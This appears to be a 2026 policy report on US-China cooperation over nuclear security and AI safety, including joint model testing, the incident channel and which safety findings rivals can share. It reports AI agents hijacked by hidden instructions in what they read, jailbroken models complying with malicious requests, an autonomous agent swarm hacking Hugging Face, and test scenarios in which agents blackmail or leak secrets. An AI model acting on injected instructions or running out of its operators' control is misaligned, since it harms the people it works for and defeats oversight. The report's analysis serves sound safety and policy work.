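Some people objected to sharing weapon locks even with a trustworthy recipient. A government that fears theft or a rogue officer may store its warheads apart from its missiles. With reliable locks, it has less reason to do so and might spread assembled weapons among its forces, where they could be used sooner but would be more exposed to accident. This was a serious worry about Pakistan, which faces a stronger neighbour, India, and might want its weapons ready in a crisis.

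In the American case, deployment came before the locks. The United States already had weapons in Europe when Agnew saw the lone sentry, and the locks made that deployment safer. Refusing to share locks with China did not keep its force small, either. Hecker puts the Chinese arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads and says the force is growing and becoming readier for use. The Chinese government had its own reasons for the expansion, and nobody can say whether American locks would have changed its pace. But anyone who defends withholding locks to discourage riskier deployment has to explain why it failed to do so here.

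### Nuclear security work since the Cox report

Cooperation between the weapons laboratories never properly resumed, so nuclear security work moved to China's civilian institutes under a 1997 agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. In 2005 the two countries held a second demonstration of systems for protecting nuclear material, and before the 2008 Olympics they improved security at sites holding radioactive sources near the Beijing venues. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported the physicist Hui Zhang's proposal to restart the laboratory exchanges with less sensitive work that both sides found useful.

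The largest result was the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security near Beijing. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on it in January 2011, and it opened in March 2016. Its purposes include training people to guard and account for nuclear material, and testing security equipment. Pregenzer wrote during its design that its test facilities would largely follow those at Sandia. If staff in both countries test alarms and sensors in similar ways, they have something close to a shared evaluation method.

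The centre's methods could also apply to military sites, since fences and alarms work much the same way around a warhead store as around a power plant. Hecker believes that China's weapons facilities benefited from the civilian work, but says he does not know how much they adopted, because direct contact was lost after 1999. Sharing through civilian work meant that both sides disclosed less, but it left the Americans unable to check the results at the weapons facilities, where they mattered most.

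Stanford University ran a parallel, unofficial programme with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014. It mostly avoided arguments over technology transfer by leaving hardware out, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). The participants worked on defining threats, such as a terrorist with a radioactive "dirty bomb", and on what a security system would need to do about them. Brandt and Hecker reasoned that China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted, so it was more useful to discuss which dangers to prepare for. The collaboration paused in early 2020 because of the pandemic.

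Official contact had stalled by 2026, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) blames on strategic competition. NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, has helped to keep unofficial talks going since 2018. It co-hosted the latest round at the Center of Excellence on 28 and 29 July with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Chinese state body that runs the centre. The experts discussed using AI to detect intruders, rules for small modular reactors, and ways to strengthen the norm against attacks on civilian nuclear sites. They identified subjects on which the two governments could cooperate, but NTI mentions no exchange of data or joint test.

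## What have AI agreements produced so far?

American and Russian weapons engineers worked on joint safety projects for more than a decade after their governments approved the work. The governments that have tested AI models together are allies, and even they have found it hard to get matching results.

### Joint tests among allies

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. Under it, the institutes would work towards a common way of testing models, exchange staff, share what they learned about models' abilities and risks, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

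The institutes published the findings of their first joint test together that November. Anthropic, an American AI company, had let both examine an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in October. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, software and AI development, and whether its safeguards could withstand attempts to bypass them. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the scores with those of other models.

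The two teams reached slightly different verdicts on hacking. The American institute set 40 publicly available security challenges, of which the new model solved 32.5% and the best comparison model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them developed privately. The new model solved 36% of those it classed as apprentice level, against 29% for the best comparison model. The disagreement is small, because the American gap came down to one challenge (13 solved instead of 14). But a government that had seen only one of the two results might have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the new model was an advance.

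Another piece of joint work showed that a much larger source of disagreement is how much effort testers put in. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. When the American institute ran an existing public test of this on the same Claude model, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. American staff and British specialists then wrote new attacks, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. Scores on tests of what a model can do also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out the most a model can do. Two institutes could therefore agree on every test question and still report very different risks.

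Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In a first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, work in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results.

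Singapore led the second round in early 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm, and had both people and another language model grade the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automatic grader's reliability also varied. The participants recommended clearer instructions for human graders and translations that take account of local culture.

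The third round, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, and that the models' scores mattered less. Nine of the ten members, all but the United States, are named as taking part in the second and third rounds.

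In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its two best-known members had already dropped "safety" from their own names, becoming Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network kept its ten members, which do not include China. Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

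On this report's two questions, the allies have exchanged information and have started but not finished building a shared evaluation method. This was possible partly because companies cooperated. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A memorandum between governments could not have produced that result without OpenAI's cooperation.

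### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China agreed to open official AI talks when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments published separate accounts and announced no date for a second session.

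Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their published accounts. The United States had already made a similar promise in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so the new development was China's agreement. The statement did not require either country to disclose anything about its command systems or give either a way to check the other's. It was useful as a norm, but the two countries shared no safety findings through it.

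Direct engagement between China and the US on AI safety then stopped for two years, from the Geneva talks until the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety.

### The Beijing summit and the New York talks

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent listed the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. A contributor to DigiChina's expert forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought that starting to build institutions for shared vulnerabilities was one of the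 summit's major but less noticed results.

The subject had become more pressing in April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose skill at hacking worried officials in both capitals. In July Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead an American delegation to AI talks in September, the first official ones of Trump's presidency.

A dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another model's output, nearly ended those talks. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September Bessent nevertheless met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national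 security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how this would work.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks two years earlier. Moving AI into the trade talks has an advantage because Bessent and He meet often and have the presidents' attention. But either side could then withhold cooperation on AI safety to bargain over tariffs, rare earths and chips. Trade officials also do not test models, so any technical exchange would need to involve other people.

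### The September texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its account of the results the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the three relevant sentences of the American fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

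The Chinese text matches it almost point for point. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November and a communication channel for incidents. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the presidents wanted to use the dialogue to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

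The American and Chinese statements use different names for the subject. According to the White House, the presidents agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump favours the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese statement kept "artificial intelligence". American officials clearly do not mean to cover only future machines, but their text could be read that way, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people at almost everything. The two sides have not publicly agreed on what counts as an incident either. With both "superintelligence" and "incident" unsettled, an official who would prefer not to report an incident has a lot of room to avoid doing so.

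The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what kind of notification each side would give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He did not rule out exchanging findings or tests, but an American official who proposed a jointly run test would have to show that it was neither a step toward global governance nor a scheme of control.

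The two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on preventing and managing crises. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026) reports this as an addition to the eight agreed points, which include the AI dialogue and the incident channel. It is therefore uncertain which line of communication an officer would use if an AI system in a military network did something its operators had not intended.

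### Testing before release

Bessent went further on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the Americans expected to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

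This was the first public sign that either government might share its AI testing methods with the other. But Bessent called it an expectation, and the September texts contain nothing like it. "Best practices" could mean many things. A list of the dangers that testers look for would be easy to share, and developers already publish much of it. The recipient would learn far more from the questions in a test of biological knowledge, or from the prompts that get past a safeguard.

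A week later, on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and their governments described the AI part of the meeting differently. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not record an agreement on these points, and it does not mention the incident channel, testing, or military AI.

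Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. People would always have a part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, he said, and it would not act on its own in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, also reported him saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

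A promise to keep humans in charge of "any military decisions" would cover a missile-defence system that fires by itself because a person would be too slow, but a promise covering only "major military actions" would not, unless the interception counted as a major action. The broad version would also go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until China publishes its own version, the understanding rests on the American account.

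Bessent had raised an exchange of testing practices nine days earlier, but neither the Chinese account nor his remarks, as Reuters reported them, describe one at Shenzhen. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue there or counted the presidents' conversation as the November round.

### What the channel could be used for

On the public record, the United States and China have started a dialogue, held at least one session and agreed to set up a channel. Neither government has named the office that would answer it, published a threshold for sending an alert or described what the recipient should do with one. Neither has reported sending an alert, a test method or a test result to the other. Some of this may exist in private, since governments seldom publish the working rules of a crisis line.

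A July 2026 incident shows why the threshold is hard to set. According to Lim and Kok, an autonomous swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a similar swarm had reached a Chinese company, Beijing would have wanted to know at once that no American agency had ordered the attack. An alert could tell it that, but the sender would also be admitting that an American company had lost control of its agents and revealing roughly what those agents could do. The satellite notices that China and NASA exchange are much easier to send because disclosing a planned manoeuvre isn't embarrassing.

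The people most likely to notice such an event work for companies. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a missing element. An incident channel between two treasuries or foreign ministries can only pass on what companies report to their governments, and neither government has announced what its companies must report to the channel.

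### Testing a rival's models without an agreement

American officials can test many Chinese models without China's permission because the leading Chinese companies let anyone download them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

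These are safety findings in the strict sense, and DeepSeek's engineers could read them. A result about a rival's AI thus crossed the border without an agreement, though in only one direction. But it came as part of a commercial argument, with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presenting the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Chinese readers had good reason to suspect that CAISI had chosen tests that favored American models, and no Chinese team had agreed on the method beforehand.

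Chinese testers cannot easily do the same in return. Most leading American models are closed, so outsiders can only send them questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access from China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report. The two governments therefore have different reasons to want an exchange. China would gain evidence that it cannot collect itself. The United States can already measure Chinese models once they are public, so it would gain mainly from learning about unreleased ones. Bessent's phrase "before their release" refers to that stage, when companies and governments guard their secrets most closely.

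### China's talks with Britain, Singapore and France

Other governments have found it easier to talk to China about AI. Britain invited China to the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China and the United States were among 28 countries that signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. British and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in 2025. France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. In June 2024, Singapore and China opened a digital policy dialogue with AI governance on the agenda.

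The public results of these agreements are declarations and meetings. Britain has perhaps the world's most capable government body for testing AI, but its published joint tests have been with allies. This is some evidence that hostility between Washington and Beijing is not the only obstacle. Britain and France hold secrets shared by their allies and depend on American companies for access to leading models, so neither could pass much on to China even if it wanted to.

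Singapore has come closest to linking the two sides. It led two of the network's joint testing exercises, one of which covered Mandarin and Cantonese, though no Chinese institution took part in it. In April 2025 it also hosted a conference where more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States, drew up research priorities for AI safety. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Researchers can use it to see which problems their foreign colleagues consider worth solving. The participants left any later shared test to whoever took up the work.

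### Unofficial dialogues

Scholars and former officials kept talking during the two years when governments did not. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

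The 13th round of the CISS dialogue on AI and international security met in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. More than 30 people took part, and speakers included Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defense, and Da Wei, CISS's director. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes work on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. The participants used specific scenarios to discuss how to manage risks and what each side means by "loss of control".

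The American and Chinese weapons laboratories needed a joint glossary, and an AI incident channel needs agreed definitions too. If an American official regards an agent that ignores a shutdown command as a loss of control, and a Chinese official reserves the term for a system that nobody can shut down at all, the American will send alerts that the Chinese official considers unnecessary. The two governments could adapt a tiered list of risks agreed in Dubai into a threshold for alerts, though they have not announced that they are using one.

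A broader dialogue on the digital economy produced a consensus agreement in October 2025, with recommendations for both governments. The National Committee on US-China Relations published it (NCUSCR, 2025). The participants discussed semiconductors, AI, mobile networks and proposals for more communication between the governments. Bessent gave his speech on testing to the same organisation a year later. This suggests that officials listen to people involved in such dialogues, but it does not show that the recommendations changed policy.

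The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than policy specialists. The first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the Western side and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power in unauthorised ways, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about what it can do. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai covered emergency planning and how developers could show that their systems were safe.

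A red line for AI, like the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on nuclear tests, is a threshold that the two sides have not agreed how to measure. Scientists have begun to work on this problem for AI. In 2025 a group led by Joshua Clymer, which included researchers from Fudan University in Shanghai, examined the red line on self-improvement because it was unclear what meaningful human approval would involve. They described how dangers could arise when AI agents do much of the work of developing AI, and proposed four minimum safeguards.

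### Joint papers

American and Chinese researchers also write papers together as part of their ordinary work, far more often than officials meet. Stanford University's AI Index found that joint AI publications by researchers in the two countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. There were 2.5 times as many as between Britain and China, the next most productive pair. The number rose only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021.

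The magazine *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. In 2024, there were 134 out of 4,497. The number of joint papers therefore held roughly steady, but their share fell from about 3.0% to 2.7% as the field grew.

These counts cover all AI research, and most of the papers have nothing to do with safety. Still, joint papers probably contribute more to a shared evaluation method than any meeting has so far, because researchers who write together usually test on the same public benchmarks and can rerun each other's code. The British institute has also published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. But joint papers cannot provide access to unreleased models or secret tests. University researchers seldom have either, and they cannot speak for a government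 when something goes wrong.

### Do the talks inform Washington, or only look good?

Some former American officials argue that talking to China is valuable whatever the talks produce. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

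Chu's argument has precedent, since the American fusion programme learned most of what it knew about Soviet fusion from exchange visits. But on those visits, specialists spent weeks at a time in each other's laboratories. A day of talks between trade officials reveals policy rather than engineering, and Washington can already learn a good deal about Chinese models by downloading them. The talks are more useful for finding out how the Chinese government would react in a crisis. Chu's last point also discourages the exchange of safety findings, because if one side says openly that it wants to learn about weaknesses to exploit them, the other will not send anyone who knows about them.

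Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, makes a different case for the incident channel, one that does not depend on either side learning the other's secrets. He told Lim and Kok that the channel requires no strategic trust, only recognition that both countries are vulnerable. Named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University suggested a smaller step, telling the Associated Press in September that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible and that the presidents needed only to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

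Those who think the talks are for show can point to what the two governments did around them. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent, the main advocate of the dialogue, said after Shenzhen that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards the American "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

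This behaviour suggests that neither side will make sacrifices for the talks, but it does not prove that the talks are empty. A government can compete hard and still want to avoid an accident, as Washington and Moscow did throughout the Cold War. Harjani thought the two sides could easily set up a notification system, but doubted they would use it well and expected little change in the competition. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), also from the Associated Press, found no major breakthroughs at the September summit but quoted a more hopeful analyst, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing. Wang saw the working groups and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship.

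Experience with earlier hotlines favours the doubters. In 1999, a year after the United States and China agreed to set up a line between their presidents, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In both cases China had a political reason not to talk, because answering might have looked like accepting the American explanation.

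An AI incident might be different if the state that caused it made the call, since that state would have a strong reason to explain that it had not attacked anybody. But the other side would still have to answer and decide whether to believe the explanation. China left many of NASA's notices about satellites unanswered for years before it began sending its own, so silence after the first AI alert would not prove that the channel had failed permanently.

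## Which AI safety findings can be shared without passing on capability?

An incident alert reports only that something has gone wrong. Helping a rival prevent the next incident means sharing findings about how AI models fail and how to fix them. Those findings are hard to separate from capability, because a change that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety method that nobody can share without also passing on capability. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Because people mark down abuse and obvious falsehoods as well as answers that miss the point, the process makes the model both better behaved and more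 useful. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a small version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion, and the trained models also produced less toxic text.

RLHF also works for any set of preferences. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research organisation, notes that trainers can use the method to instil freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. *Position* (2026) similarly warns that alignment methods, which make models do what people intend, are also useful to censors. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that some current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since finer control over a model also helps malicious operators. Neither of the last two papers calls for the research to stop.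 *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests looking for methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving operators that finer control. If such methods exist, rivals would probably find them easier to share.

### How much do safety and ability overlap?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety tests and general ability. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of the twelve scores that spread the models furthest apart. This average captured about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The team calculated how closely the ranking of models by this average matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the same order,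 zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. Two ability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, and the team counted anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
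| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked models' general ability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. On some other tests, more capable models did worse, because they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

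Ren and colleagues compared different models, so their correlations don't show whether sharing a safety technique would pass on capability. More capable models score higher on TruthfulQA because they know more facts, but telling a rival that its model did badly on the test would hardly help it build a better one. To find out whether a technique passes on capability, researchers would have to apply it to one model and measure the model's general ability before and after.

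Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and analysed 48 of the tests. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with general ability than with one another, though the correlation with general ability was sometimes negative. In one widely used bias test, the model reads that Maria and John go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may reason badly, and scores on this test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias test when they release a model.

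Desai and colleagues also found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models in different orders. Refusal stood out as separate from ability, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Tests graded by a language model resembled one another more than tests of the same subject did. Two governments could therefore both test for "refusal" and reach different verdicts, so a shared evaluation method would have to specify the grader as well as the subject.

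*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' behaviour with a separate measure of their general knowledge. Models that knew more completed more tasks (a correlation of +0.60). They also behaved worse in invented scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44), but this link weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who had built them. The sample has few models per developer, and the knowledge tests may miss skills that agents need, but the result suggests that a good part of safety depends on developers' training choices. Findings about those choices could be worth sharing, and could reveal little about how to make a model more knowledgeable.

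Larger models are not consistently safer than small ones. *DeepSight* (2026) found that larger open models were more honest, scoring 0.47 against 0.40 on a test called MASK. But *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 3 family, unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% in the smallest model to 14.5% in the largest, which often gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes a model's capabilities, meaning what it knows and can do, from its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. Lying under pressure is a propensity, so a finding that a model does this gives a rival little to copy. If the finding is that the model can plan a cyberattack, which is a capability, a rival can learn something about how advanced its maker is from the result alone.

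### Four risks and four areas of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research against four risks of working with a rival. The research might advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone. It might help the rival more than it helps the state sharing the work. It might expose secrets outside AI, as when a study of AI-assisted hacking requires detailed knowledge of a country's own networks. And it might give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides use.

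Research on verification mechanisms can be shared with relatively little risk of passing on capability. These are technical procedures for checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it or whether the training data included a particular dataset. Knowing how to confirm the size of a training run does little to help anyone train a better model. The inspector checks what the developer has already declared, so the procedure need not reveal anything more. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

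Most of the risk comes from the development work. Engineers who design a check for AI chips may need to know how the chips work, and inspectors in a data centre would see its security arrangements. A partner could also build in a flaw that lets it pass the check while cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which makes sabotage harder to hide.

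Others have reached similar conclusions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that verification technology encourages collaboration because every country gains when all adopt the same standard, and cites the 1988 nuclear test measurements as a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes testing verification systems bilaterally before more countries join. But the 1988 teams brought instruments that already worked, while Bucknall and colleagues describe the methods for checking computing use as nascent. They also consider formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, badly underdeveloped for language models. Many of these checks also need something like an information barrier, and no state has yet adopted one for warheads. Rivals can share verification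 research relatively safely, but that doesn't make it likely to succeed soon.

**Protocols** carry even less technical risk, because they record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues include in this category company safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, standards for protecting model weights from theft, and joint reviews of the scientific literature. The International AI Safety Report, to which 30 countries including the United States and China contributed, shows that joint reviews are possible. The main danger is political manoeuvring. Governments and companies have long used standards bodies to favour their own products, and Chinese organisations have enforced telecommunications standards they had largely pushed through themselves. A protocol can also be so vague that nobody has to change anything.

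**Shared infrastructure** means common software, computing power or other facilities for safety research. It is riskier because it is general-purpose. A cluster of chips built for safety experiments can also be used to train a dangerous model, and whoever helps to build it can tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues see one safeguard in both sides using the same machines, since neither can easily make rapid progress on them without the other noticing. They also make an exception for general testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, which is already public and contains no information about national systems.

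**Evaluations** are the most awkward of the four because safety researchers most need to compare notes on them. To find the worst a model can do, testers have to bring out its full ability, and their methods may also do so in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which sharply improved results on many tasks and which some developers have since written into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a score to aim at. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can draw on national secrets, and a joint exercise may require access to the models, which allied institutes have obtained only with the developers' consent.

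Evaluations of false or biased content avoid most of these problems. So does research on making tests reliable, for example by checking whether the questions were in a model's training data. Bucknall and colleagues stress that their ranking is no reason to avoid the two harder areas.

The ranking is based on argument rather than on counts of leaks or measurements of what past joint work had transferred. It also leaves out the benefits of cooperation in each area, which a government would want to weigh against the risks. All 22 authors listed Western institutions, so a Chinese assessment might differ. A Chinese engineer might worry less about advancing American capabilities and more about what an inspector would see in a data centre.

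### RAND's advice to stay off technical matters

The RAND commentary, published three months earlier, recommends more caution. It accepts that the United States has an interest in the safety of Chinese AI, and takes the usual analogy, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a reason to build relationships early. But it suggests that avoiding technical cooperation altogether may be safer.

RAND describes several ways in which safety work can pass on capability. Some techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), directly improve both safety and capability. Other work can be repurposed. For example, a test of how well a model assists hackers could be used to train a model to hack better. Safety research can also produce insights that improve capability later. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has in a few cases led to more efficient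 designs, which help developers short of computing power, including Chinese companies under American export controls.

RAND also objects that sharing safety research could speed up deployment even if no technique leaks, much as seatbelts and brakes let a driver go faster. China might put more controllable AI into weapons or power grids sooner, while the AI was still unreliable enough to cause a disaster. American officials had a similar worry about sharing coded locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan.

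RAND therefore prefers subjects such as risk-management frameworks, red lines, how to run a safety institute, incident reporting and "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a stated precaution once a model reaches a stated level of ability. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it.

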